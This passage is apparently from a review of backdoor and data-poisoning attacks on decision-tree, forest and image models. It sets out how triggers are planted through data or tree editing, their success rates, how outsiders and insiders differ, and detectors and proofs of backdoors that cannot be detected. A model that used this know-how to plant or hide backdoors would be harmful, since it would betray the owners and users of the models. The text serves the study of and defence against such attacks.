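| Adult Census Income | 24 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 98.5 |
| Bank Marketing | 47 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 95.2 |
| Forest Cover Type | 0.6 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Credit Card Fraud | 0.2 | 99.95 | 99.96 | 99.93 |
| Higgs Boson | 47 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 100.0 |

Across all target labels, the success rate on XGBoost ranged from 93.55 to 100 per cent. Rare labels are the better test, because the published formula for the success rate includes inputs that already belong to the target class. In the credit-card data, 99.8 per cent of transactions belong to the more common class, so an untouched model might come close to the 99.87 per cent success rate for that label. Class frequency cannot explain the 99.93 per cent rate for the rare label, which only 0.2 per cent of transactions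 have.

The trigger in *CatBack* is a shift rather than a rule of the general form. It adds the same amounts to the features of every input and keeps each result within the feature's valid range. If a trigger for irises added 0.5 to petal width, it would turn 0.2 into 0.7 and 1.3 into 1.8. The altered flowers would share no particular petal width, so a premise of fixed ranges could not describe them.

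Two older attacks in the same study are closer to Huang and colleagues' rules, because they set chosen features to fixed values. The first, adapted from an image attack named BadNets, draws these values at random from each feature's valid range. With 2 per cent of the rows altered, its success rate on XGBoost was between 99.7 and 100 per cent across the five datasets, slightly higher than the shift's on the two smallest datasets.

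The other attack, Tabdoor, sets the three most important features to their most common values. It reached more than 99 per cent on four of the datasets but only 18.6 per cent on Adult Census Income. Many real people in that dataset probably have the same common values but a different label, so their rows contradict the altered ones. A rule is easier to plant where few real examples contradict it, which fits the success of the rare Mercedes in the fraud data.

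The shift attack also worked on Google's AutoML, a commercial service that chooses and trains models automatically. When the researchers altered 2 per cent of the rows in the training data, the attack succeeded on 97 to 100 per cent of inputs, and the service gave no warning.

These attackers could see the whole training set when they designed the trigger, which many outsiders cannot do. With only a tenth of the data, their success rate against XGBoost fell to 82.7 per cent on Bank Marketing but stayed above 95 per cent on the other four datasets.

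### What an outside poisoner lacks

Huang and colleagues describe the example-based method as "essentially a data augmentation/poisoning method". This is partly accurate, because the method changes the data and leaves the training algorithm alone. But someone who only contributes records to a dataset could not carry it out, because it requires reading the trained trees, adding examples to individual trees' samples and retraining until the rule holds. An outside poisoner usually submits records once, without seeing the trees or knowing whether the attack has worked.

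The average number of examples added per tree understates the total for the forest. For a forest of 200 trees on MNIST, the method added an average of 2,501 examples per changed tree, or 4 per cent of the 60,000 training images. A majority is 101 trees, and each has its own unlearned paths, so the total is about 253,000 additions, more than four times the size of the training set. The same calculation gives 44 per cent of the training set for Cod-RNA and five times the training set for the malware data.

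An outsider would not need to match these totals, because one example in the common dataset can end up in the samples of many trees. Khan and Abusaqer planted their patch in a forest of 100 trees with 400 altered images. However, their patch was a conspicuous trigger, while Huang and colleagues averaged over random rules and required every unlearned path to be corrected. The additions per tree are therefore a poor guide to how many records an outsider would need. Kühlem and colleagues note that an attacker without access to the model does not know how many records to add.

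An outsider also faces practical obstacles. Companies often remove duplicates before training, which would reduce 200 identical records to one. They may also drop the feature that carries the pattern. Kühlem and colleagues expect that getting false records into a well-protected dataset would be harder than designing them, although a dishonest broker or local branch might manage it. They consider the risk from outsiders relatively low in their two scenarios, and attacks by insiders with access to the models and data comparatively easy.

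An insider also leaves less evidence than an outsider, whose false records remain in the dataset for anyone to inspect. The example-based method adds its examples only to the samples used to train individual trees, so a customer who checks the shared training set will find nothing wrong.

### How much of the equivalence remains

The objection does not refute the claim that embedding a malicious rule is a backdoor attack. Huang and colleagues' definition already covers people who train a model or can modify it, and a dishonest training service has all the access that the example-based method needs. But the objection does mean that Huang and colleagues' perfect rule accuracy cannot be used as evidence about outsiders who poison a dataset. That evidence has to come from experiments such as Khan and Abusaqer's or those in *CatBack*, which show that outsiders can succeed, but that the result depends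 on the data, the model and the rule.

The equivalence also requires that the attacker be able to produce inputs that satisfy the rule. This is easy to overlook in the white-patch example, because anyone can add a patch to a digital image. But an applicant for health insurance cannot change their age or city to match a planted pattern without making a false statement, which could invalidate the contract. In Kühlem and colleagues' scenarios, each pattern is useful only to people who already fit it, and an attacker would probably have to plant several to gain much.

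The equivalence also fails in reverse, since a shift like the one in *CatBack* is a backdoor but not a rule of the general form. A search for fixed feature ranges could miss such a backdoor, which weakens the claim that extraction is equivalent to defence. Huang and colleagues themselves call extraction a strong notion of detection, because it has to recover the rule itself, not just establish that one exists. A defender can also reject suspicious inputs or prune the model without learning the rule.

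Finally, their definition depends on whether the control is authorised. They describe an adversary as using the embedded knowledge to control the model "without authorisation". A contractor who secretly embedded the Iris rule to get false labels would therefore be carrying out a backdoor attack. If the model's owner had asked for the same rule, there would be no attack, even though the same algorithm could produce an identical tree.

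## The view that access, permission and purpose decide what counts as an attack

If an attacker and an owner can use the same algorithm to produce the same tree, it is impossible to tell from the tree which of them wanted the rule. One response is to treat embedding as a neutral technique, and to decide whether it is an attack by who used it, through what access and for what purpose. Huang and colleagues do not argue for this view, but their wording fits it. They introduce the Iris rule as expert knowledge, and later use it in a test of extracting "backdoor knowledge". They also distinguish "good" knowledge, which makes a model more robust, from "bad" knowledge, such as a backdoor.

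### What the NIST definitions depend on

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference by an adversary during a model's training. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data, and in model poisoning, the adversary controls the model's parameters. A backdoor poisoning attack makes the model behave as the adversary chose whenever an input follows a particular pattern, called the trigger.

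The terms "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" describe the channel an attack uses, while "backdoor poisoning" describes its result, so a single attack can be both data poisoning and backdoor poisoning. If an adversary used them, the example-based method would be data poisoning and the tree-editing method would be model poisoning. If a doctor used them with the hospital's consent, neither would be poisoning, because all the definitions require an adversary.

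The NIST glossary has no entry for "adversary". The closest thing to a criterion is the definition of an integrity violation, the category that includes backdoors. Such a violation is deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the predictions the adversary wants, but the definition does not specify whose intentions determine those objectives.

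Access also affects what kind of attack a rule belongs to. A backdoor attacker needs some control over training, and also over later inputs in order to add the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues list subpopulation poisoning as a separate attack, in which the attacker changes the model's answers for a whole group of inputs that share certain feature values. The inputs already have those values, so nobody has to add a trigger. The pattern that Kühlem and colleagues planted for accountants in York with heart disease fits this description better than that of a backdoor, because applicants cannot honestly acquire the pattern. The general form of a rule nevertheless covers both backdoors and subpopulation poisoning.

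Permission to use a channel is different from permission to change the model through it. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases of poisoning that show this:

- In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and took it down after less than a day because of what users had taught it.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would let their malicious messages through.
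- Someone submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which made the VirusTotal service misclassify that family.

In each case, outsiders were allowed to send the messages, emails and files, but not to use them to corrupt the system. If permission decides what counts as an attack, it has to cover purpose as well as access.

### Insiders and outsiders

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, distinguish two ways to plant a backdoor. An insider with access to the system can change the model's parameters or structure directly, but they consider such access a very strong assumption. An attacker can also add a few examples to the training data without knowing the model or seeing the rest of the data.

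They tested the data route on face-recognition neural networks, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Adding five images was enough to make a network mistake one chosen face for another person's. Adding about 50 was enough to plant a pattern that anyone could wear, such as a particular pair of glasses, and that worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

An insider can use the data route, and an outside training service can use the model route. Companies often have their own staff collect and label data, and Chen and colleagues point out that one dishonest member of that team could add the images. Knowing which route was used narrows down what the attacker could do, but it doesn't identify the attacker or show what they had permission to do.

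The five-image attack also raises an objection to the view. Its trigger is a single photograph and slight variations of it, in which each colour value differs by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The local robustness rule covers the same kind of region. Such a rule protects the input against small disturbances if its label is correct, but is a backdoor if the label is another person's name. Someone could tell which it is by checking the label, without knowing who embedded the rule or why.

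A false label is therefore a reason to suspect an attack, but it does not prove one. Owners sometimes embed false labels on purpose, as in the watermarks described below, and a doctor can embed a false rule by mistake.

### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker who controls training labels may not be trying to plant a backdoor. Calzavara and colleagues designed Timber, an algorithm that flips labels to make a decision tree or forest less accurate overall. They assume the attacker knows the training data, the training algorithm and its settings, but can change only the labels.

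At each step, Timber calculates how much accuracy the model would lose from each possible flip, makes the most damaging one, and repeats the process on the altered data. Brute force would require growing 2.5 million trees to make 500 flips in a set of 5,000 examples. One flip rarely changes the splits near the root, so Timber finds the first node on the example's path where the flip could change the best split, and regrows only the part of the tree from there down. On Spambase, a collection of emails, this reduced the running time from almost seven hours to just over three.

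Calzavara and colleagues measured the damage to random forests with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. Flipping 10 per cent of the training labels lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.58 on Wine, from 0.97 to 0.72 on Breast Cancer, from 0.92 to 0.70 on Spambase and from 0.88 to 0.39 on Musk2.

An attacker who wants the model to fail on ordinary inputs needs no trigger. The NIST taxonomy classes this as an availability attack, meaning one that stops people from getting reliable service. The owner can usually detect it by monitoring the model's accuracy, but that would not reveal a successful backdoor. This attacker and one who plants a backdoor may have the same access to the training data, so the difference between their attacks comes from their purposes.

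A careless annotator also puts wrong labels into training data, but Khan and Abusaqer's experiment showed that random mistakes harm a forest much less than deliberately chosen ones. Calzavara and colleagues left random flipping out of their comparison because it performed so poorly as an attack. Heavy damage from a few wrong labels therefore suggests that someone chose them. It doesn't prove it, because an honest annotator who always confuses the same two kinds of case could also do concentrated damage.

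### Rules that an owner wants

Expert rules are most useful when data are scarce, because a tree can learn a separate leaf for a pattern only if it has enough examples. If a medical model had the same minimum leaf size as Kühlem and colleagues' fraud model, it could not learn a separate leaf for a condition that affected only a dozen patients in the data, however well doctors understood the condition. An expert could add the missing test by editing the tree.

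Huang and colleagues tested random rules rather than a real expert's, so their results show that a forest's predictions would follow a doctor's rule, but not that the diagnoses would improve.

There is better evidence for local robustness. The table gives the full results of the experiment described earlier, in which Huang and colleagues embedded the robustness rule for 200 training examples from each dataset. Robustness is the average share of altered inputs, with every feature within a distance d of its original value, that got the right label. Robustness and clean accuracy are in per cent:

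| Dataset | d | Robustness, original | Robustness, example-based | Robustness, tree-editing | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, example-based | Clean accuracy, tree-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.6 | 95.6 | 97.5 | 100 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.5 | 94.2 | 95.4 | 100 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.05 | 91.9 | 93.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 100 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 94.2 |
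| Sensorless | 0.01 | 92.8 | 95.1 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Malware | 0.1 | 72.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 69.4 |

Tree editing reaches 100 per cent because it can embed a whole range of values. If the range extends at least d on either side of the original value, every altered input falls inside it. The example-based method adds single points, and the retrained tree may draw its boundaries too close to them.

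Tree editing reduced clean accuracy only slightly on most datasets. On Breast Cancer, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 94.7 per cent, or less than one extra mistake among 171 test cases. On the malware data, it fell by 1.6 points, or more than 300 extra mistakes among 21,000 test records.

These figures measure robustness only around the examples for which Huang and colleagues had embedded rules, which on MNIST were 200 of the 60,000 training images. They also tested a training method that tries to make the whole model robust, though it works well only when there are two labels. This method raised robustness to 98.5 per cent and clean accuracy to 96.5 per cent on Breast Cancer, but lowered both on Cod-RNA. The researchers accept that such a method does more for a model's overall robustness, and recommend embedding rules for a few especially important inputs.

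An ownership watermark is closer to a backdoor. The owner of a model embeds rules with arbitrary labels. If a competitor later offers a suspiciously similar model, the owner sends it inputs that satisfy the rules and checks whether it gives the planted labels. Like a backdoor's, these rules have triggers and leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, and the owner keeps them secret so that a thief cannot look for and remove them.

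The strength of this proof depends on the number of rules and labels. Suppose the owner chooses each rule's label at random from k possible labels and tests one input for each of m rules. A model that has nothing to do with the owner's will match all of them with probability

(1/k)ᵐ

Huang and colleagues embedded at most nine rules at once. With nine rules, the chance of an accidental match would be about one in 2.4 billion on Sensorless, which has 11 labels, but one in 512 on the malware data, which have two. The owner would therefore want more rules for the malware data.

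A watermark can also create a weakness. If a watermark rule in an intrusion detector assigned the label "normal", anyone who discovered it could get an attack past the detector. The owner could avoid this by using only the label "attack", but the labels would then no longer be random. An unrelated detector might also label such odd inputs "attack", so a match would be weaker evidence of copying.

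### Four cases compared

The table below sorts four uses of embedding by channel, permission and disclosure. The last column shows whether each use counts as an attack if permission has to cover the rule itself.

| Case | Channel | Permission | Disclosed to the model's users? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor adds a rule to a hospital's model | Data or model | The hospital agrees to the rule | Yes | No |
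| An owner adds a watermark | Data or model | The owner decides | Perhaps that it exists, but not the rules | No |
| A vendor adds a secret rule to a customer's model | Data or model | To train the model, but not to add the rule | No | Yes |
| An outsider plants examples in a shared dataset | Data | None, or only to contribute honest data | No | Yes |

The channel does not distinguish the attacks from the other cases, because a doctor and a vendor can use the same channel. Disclosure does not either, because a watermark has to stay secret to be useful. Classifying the cases by permission gives the expected result in all four, but only because each model has an obvious owner who can give or refuse permission.

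### A developer who hides a rule from users

Suppose a lender builds its own credit model and embeds a rule that approves any application containing a certain combination of values. It gives this combination to friends of its directors and tells everyone else that the model's decisions depend only on their ability to repay. The lender owns the data and the model and has authorised the rule, so this is not an attack by the standard used in the table. It also does not clearly meet the NIST definition of an integrity violation, because the model is doing what its owner intended. But the lender has deceived the other applicants about the model in much the same way as the vendor's customer was deceived.

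One answer is to keep the word "attack" for people who act against the model's owner and to call the lender's conduct fraud. A security team then knows whose interests it is protecting. But a company looking for attacks on its models has no reason to examine rules it approved itself, so any check on the lender would have to come from outside the company.

The alternative is to require permission from everyone who relies on the model. This would be too strict if it meant disclosing every rule. A bank would have to publish the exact criteria of its fraud detector, which would help fraudsters evade it, and every secret watermark would count as an attack.

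A better, narrower condition is that a hidden rule is an attack on users if it makes the model behave contrary to what they have been told about it. The bank's customers know that it looks for suspicious payments, so keeping the criteria secret does not mislead them, but the lender's applicants have been told something false. A watermark is acceptable under this condition if ordinary inputs don't trigger it, which the owner can test.

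Under this condition, whether a rule is an attack depends on whose permission matters. The lender's rule is an attack on the applicants, but not on the lender. The definition Huang and colleagues use does not specify who must give permission when the owner and the users disagree. The problem does not arise in their example of a training service, because the customer is both owner and user.

### An honest rule that is wrong

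Suppose that a doctor, with the hospital's consent, embeds a rule that classifies patients with certain test results as low-risk. Everyone who uses the model knows about the rule. The rule is wrong, but no one has attacked the model. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues does not cover design flaws like this one, which cause failures without an adversary.

The mistake could still do more harm than a backdoor, because a doctor's rule is meant for real patients, who will satisfy it without anyone altering their records. In the NIST glossary, a backdoor's trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people will notice the planted behaviour.

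Testing may not reveal the error, because doctors have most reason to embed a rule when the data contain few patients of the relevant kind. If one patient in 500 satisfies the premise, the chance that a test set of 171 patients (the size of the Breast Cancer test set) contains none of them is

(1 − 1/500)¹⁷¹ ≈ 0.71

In that case the rule would not affect clean accuracy. Rule accuracy would not help either, because it measures whether the model follows the rule, not whether the rule is true.

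Disclosure is more useful here than permission, because other doctors can challenge a rule they know about. But disclosure also makes the rule easier to exploit. If the mistaken rule were in an intrusion detector and labelled some harmful traffic "normal", an outsider who read about it could design an attack that the rule would label the same way. Vassilev and colleagues would class this as evasion, which means altering the inputs to a trained model, because the outsider had no part in training it.

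## What makes embedded behaviour hidden, and the view that it has no mark of its own

A doctor's mistaken rule can be public and still leave no trace in a test on 171 patients. A lender's secret rule may be easy to find for anyone who opens the model. Both rules are hidden in some sense, and in discussions of backdoors the word has at least four meanings:

- The behaviour does not show up in test results on ordinary data.
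- Nobody has told the model's users about it.
- It is hard to find by inspecting the model.
- No test can distinguish the model from one without the planted behaviour.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a rule that few real inputs satisfy. A rule can also be hidden in the sense that users haven't been told about it, and publishing it would change that without changing the model. Huang and colleagues have this second meaning in mind when they test pruning by users who are "not aware" of the embedding.

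Whether inspection would find a rule depends on the inspector's tools. An odd test for petal widths very close to 0.7 stands out in a small Iris tree but not in a forest of 200 trees. A program might still search the forest, and a better program might succeed where an earlier one failed. A claim that no detector can work needs a proof, because a list of failed detectors doesn't rule out programs that nobody has written yet.

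### What the stealthiness criterion requires

Under Huang and colleagues' stealthiness criterion, the original model should be hard to tell apart from the altered one. This makes sense only if the examiner has one model and doesn't know which it is. An examiner with both could compare the files and see the inserted tests at once, so tree editing could never meet the criterion. Huang and colleagues judge stealthiness by whether the embedding can evade detection, so the criterion requires only that detection be difficult, even if it is possible in principle.

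Huang and colleagues prove that extracting a rule is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in every case, while embedding one takes only polynomial time. They conclude that the criterion holds. But extraction demands more than detection, so proving that extraction is hard does not prove that detection is. Their own anomaly detectors separated rule-satisfying inputs from ordinary ones well. That doesn't settle the question either, because these detectors examine inputs and can find nothing until someone uses the rule.

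An edited tree may also have a simpler mark, so a model can be easy to recognise as altered even when its embedded rule is hard to extract. Ordinary training never creates an empty leaf, because every leaf is a group of training examples. The leaf that tree editing inserts for petal widths within ε of 0.7 is empty, since no iris in the table has such petals. An examiner with the original training data could run every example through every tree and list the leaves that no example reaches. Huang and colleagues did not try this, and it would miss an inserted band that happened to contain real examples.

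The same check would work on the retrained Iris tree if the added examples were missing from the shared dataset. That tree has a leaf for petals longer than 4.95 cm and between 0.65 and 1.05 cm wide, and only an added example reaches it. But if an outsider had put the examples into the shared dataset, no leaf would be empty, and the examiner would have to recognise the planted examples.

### Planted examples as natural patterns

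Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor planted through training data can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features without assumptions about the data or the attack. Many defences treat planted examples as outliers, an approach borrowed from robust statistics, where most points come from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. If the genuine points follow a bell curve, a statistician can look for points that don't fit it, but nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed.

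Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these data was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. A picture of a cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and it has no false label to arouse suspicion.

An attacker may not have to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

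The reasoning applies to tables as well as images. Suppose one dataset contains cats in hats because an attacker pasted the hats in, and another contains identical pictures because the cats were photographed wearing them. A detector that has access only to the data must classify both datasets the same way, so it will misclassify one of them. Likewise, if a botanist found two versicolors with the same measurements as the examples added to the Iris data, a decision tree trained with them would learn the same rule, and neither the data nor the tree would show whether the flowers were real.

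### What existing defences assume

Every defence therefore has to make an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds in existing work. Some defences assume that planted examples can be separated from clean ones in a neural network's internal representation of the data, and look for outliers there. An attacker who knows this can design planted examples that are not outliers. Others assume that the trigger has a certain form, for example that it is small, and can miss a trigger such as a hat.

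A defence by Jin and others assumes that planted examples do not help the model classify clean ones. The assumption is plausible for examples with false labels, but a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat may well help a model recognise cats.

The remaining assumption is that every pattern a model needs occurs in more examples in the clean data than an attacker can alter. If so, a defender can build an ensemble whose answers provably stay the same when a few training examples change. The minimum of 170 examples per leaf in Kühlem and colleagues' fraud model applied much the same idea, though perhaps not deliberately. But many useful patterns are rare, so an ensemble that remains accurate can guarantee protection against only a small number of planted examples.

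### The trigger as the strongest pattern

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest "feature" in the training data. They use "feature" to mean any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". "Pattern" is a clearer word here, because such a property is closer to the premise of a rule than to a single measurement such as petal width.

A pattern is strong if one more training example that contains it makes a large difference to the model. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the pattern when exactly k of its training examples have the pattern, not counting the example being tested. The output is a margin: the score for the example's label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength of the pattern is

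s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more photograph of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, but one more with grass in it makes little difference.

To see how a trigger behaves, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more altered images a model had trained on, the larger its margin on other altered images, while its margin on clean images did not change.

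The formal assumption is that, at the point where strength is measured, the trigger is stronger by at least δ than any other pattern found in the same number of examples. A successful attack has to raise g from a low value with no planted examples to a high value with all of them, so the trigger's strength must be large somewhere in between. But this doesn't show that the strength is large at the point of measurement, or that no natural pattern is stronger.

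Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural pattern would itself make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one instead. This is a good answer for an owner who wants to know how someone could control the model, but not for one who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data.

### The detector's guarantee and results

The detector has to find the strongest pattern without knowing what it looks like. It uses datamodels, which estimate how much including each training example raises or lowers the model's margin on every other example, and treat these effects as additive. The strength of a pattern is then roughly the average effect that examples with the pattern have on one another, minus the average effect that examples without it have on the examples with it. The detector looks for the group of examples with the largest difference.

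Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group of the right size consists of exactly the planted examples, provided that δ is large enough compared with the error in the estimated effects. But a defender doesn't know the right size, and finding the best group can take days even with commercial software. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use a faster search, which their proof does not cover. It starts with a random group and keeps making the swap that improves the group most until no swap helps. They run the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and give high scores to examples that often end up in the final groups.

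They tested the detector on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, which altered between 1.5 and 10 per cent of the training images. In each test they removed the highest-scoring images (10 per cent of the training set, or 20 per cent in one case) and trained a new model. The table shows the percentage of images with the trigger that the model labelled correctly in four of the tests. A low percentage means that the attack succeeded. Activation clustering is a defence that looks for outliers in the network's internal representation.

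| Attack | Images altered | No defence | Activation clustering | Jin and others' defence | Strongest-pattern detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 1.5 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| False labels | 5 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Correct labels, images made harder to learn | 5 | 41.9 | 51.1 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels, only the trigger added | 10 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

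Across all eight tests, the detector brought accuracy on images with the trigger to between 83.1 and 85.1 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Jin and others' defence did better on both measures in six of the tests. Their defence fell far behind only in the test in the last row, where the planted images have correct labels and may help the model classify clean images.

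A high score makes an image suspect but doesn't prove that it was planted. A planted image scored higher than a clean one between 74 and 96 per cent of the time, depending on the test. When 750 of the 50,000 training images (1.5 per cent) were planted, the detector removed 5,000 images, so at least 85 per cent of those it removed were clean.

In the test in the second row, the assumption about the strongest pattern failed at first because the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The models were trained on half of the training data, which presumably contained so many altered images that one more made no difference. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training the models on random samples of 30 per cent instead. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had altered, but a real defender would not know this.

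### Undetectable backdoors in trained models

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors planted by whoever trains the model. In its example, a bank pays an outside service to train a classifier for loan applications. The service delivers an accurate model, then tells paying applicants which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves their loans.

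They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, for a classifier whose labels are −1 and 1:

- **Backdoor** replaces the normal training algorithm. It produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and produces a new input x′ that is close to x but gets the opposite label, so h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

An embedded rule fits this definition only loosely. The embedding method corresponds to Backdoor, the rule corresponds to the key, and setting an input's features to the rule's values corresponds to Activate. But a rule always leads to the same label, and satisfying it may require a large change to the input.

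Undetectability is a comparison with Train, the algorithm that the customer asked for. A distinguisher is a program that examines one model and guesses whether Train or Backdoor produced it. Let h be a model from Train and h̃ one from Backdoor, and let A(h) = 1 mean that distinguisher A calls h suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every A that runs in polynomial time,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

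Here n is a security parameter, similar to the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. So an efficient examiner with one model can do barely better than guess.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what the distinguisher sees. Goldwasser and colleagues define a weak version in which it sees only averages such as the model's expected error, which is like checking clean accuracy. With black-box access, it can submit any inputs and see the answers. With white-box access, it gets a full description of the model. (For Huang and colleagues, by contrast, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the access of the person who embeds the rule.)

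Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every training algorithm there is a backdoor that is undetectable to anyone who can only query the model. They assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, and seeing some altered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones. Someone who can look inside the model may still find the backdoor.

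For white-box access, they prove undetectability only for two kinds of simple neural network, both with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that a faint pattern affecting only a few of many noisy variables is hard to detect. The distinguisher fails even if it has the training data. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers rely on one-way functions for digital signatures and on lattice problems for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

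The results also limit what a customer can learn about a model's local robustness. Suppose a training algorithm always produces robust models, and an undetectable backdoor exists for it. A dishonest trainer could then supply a model in which every input has a close neighbour with the opposite label, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

Later work claims white-box undetectability for more kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the claim to networks whose makers scramble them before release and introduces a version for language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends it to pre-trained image classifiers, compared with a reference model that has random noise in its weights.

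None of these proofs covers Huang and colleagues' two algorithms. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantees also require inputs with more bits than the security parameter, which rules out very small tables. If each of the four iris measurements is a whole number of millimetres between 1 and 80, there are 80⁴, or about 41 million, possible flowers, and a computer could run a tree on every one. The examiner would still have to decide whether a strip of versicolor answers among the setosas came from an attacker or from clean data, the problem Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

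### What a defender can still do

Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning can produce a backdoor that is undetectable in their sense, because existing statistical defences can find traces of it. The apparent conflict with Khaddaj and colleagues comes from different assumptions about what an examiner knows. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an examiner who compares a model with those that an agreed algorithm would produce from honest data, whereas Khaddaj and colleagues assume one who doesn't know what honest data look like.

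Their argument therefore rules out a universal detector, one that works on any dataset without further information. Most defenders have some further information. For example, every flower in the Iris table with petals up to 2.6 cm long is a setosa, so a botanist who trusted the table would question an added versicolor with petals only 1.4 cm long. The botanist is still making an assumption about the data, but there is good evidence for it.

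Someone who knows the task can also ignore where a pattern came from. The owner of an animal classifier doesn't want it to label a dog as a cat because the dog is wearing a hat, whether the hats in the training data came from an attacker or a photographer. Testing the model on dogs in hats would show whether it has this fault. But the owner has to think of testing hats, because the trusted data may contain none.

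Trusted data do not get around the white-box theorems, because the distinguisher in those theorems already has the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. A customer could demand proof that the service ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but would also have to check that the numbers used as randomness in training were genuinely random. This works only if the service supplies computing power and not expertise. The customer could also train the model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network has an equivalent version that such training leaves unchanged.

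Their other method adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This neutralises changes much smaller than the noise, whatever the model. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise is used can make larger changes.

Noise would probably be effective against a narrow rule in an edited tree. The rule's band is only 2ε wide, so noise would move most copies of a flower with a petal width of 0.7 out of it. Noise would be less effective against the retrained Iris tree, whose band runs from 0.65 to 1.05. An attacker who chose a petal width of 0.85 would still get the label versicolor if the noise changed that measurement by less than 0.2.

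A simpler remedy for tree models is to discard the suspect model and train a new one on trusted data. The retraining times that Huang and colleagues report show that this needs little computing power. A customer with only a few hundred trusted records could not replace a model trained on tens of thousands, but could still compare how that model handles new inputs with how it handles the trusted records.

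## Whether anomaly detection finds inputs that use an embedded rule

Huang and colleagues propose two detectors that compare how a forest handles a new input with how it handles trusted ones. Both depend on the conjecture that inputs using an embedded rule are outliers, meaning that the forest reaches its answer for them in an unusual way. One detector counts the trees' votes, and the other compares the paths through the trees that lead to those votes.

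### Model loss

Model loss is the share of trees that disagree with the forest's answer. For a forest M of n trees it is

loss(M, x) = 1 − (number of trees with Tᵢ(x) = M(x)) / n

The detector flags x if its loss exceeds the average loss on clean test inputs by at least a tolerance t₁:

loss(M, x) − average clean loss ≥ t₁

Suppose an attacker has edited 51 of a forest's 100 trees to follow the Iris rule. A real setosa gets nearly all the votes for setosa, so its loss is close to 0. If the attacker changes its sepal width to 2.5 and petal width to 0.7, the 51 edited trees vote versicolor and the other 49 may still vote setosa. Versicolor then wins 51 to 49, with a loss of 0.49. Even if the average clean loss were 0.1, this flower's loss would be noticeably higher.

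The detector works less well when the trees also disagree on clean inputs. The forest's answer has at least as many votes as the correct label, so the average clean loss cannot be higher than the average tree's error rate. If the trees in a forest are about as accurate as the single trees in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the average clean loss is at most 0.12 on MNIST but could be as high as 0.35 on the malware data, where a loss of 0.49 would stand out much less.

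### Activation similarity

The other detector looks for a training example that the forest handles in the same way as the new input. It considers only examples that get the same label from the forest:

AS(M, x) = the largest S(x, x′) among training examples x′ with M(x′) = M(x)

Here S(x, x′) measures how similar the two joint paths are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues base it on the L0 norm, which counts the positions where two lists differ, so S is in effect the share of trees in which both inputs take the same path. The detector flags x if AS(M, x) is no higher than a threshold t₂.

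An ordinary versicolor should closely match at least one versicolor in the training data. The altered setosa's similarity to any training flower is at most 0.49, because in each of the 51 edited trees it reaches the inserted leaf, which no training flower reaches. Its actual similarity is probably much lower, because the unedited trees send it down setosa paths and the detector compares it only with flowers that the forest classifies as versicolor.

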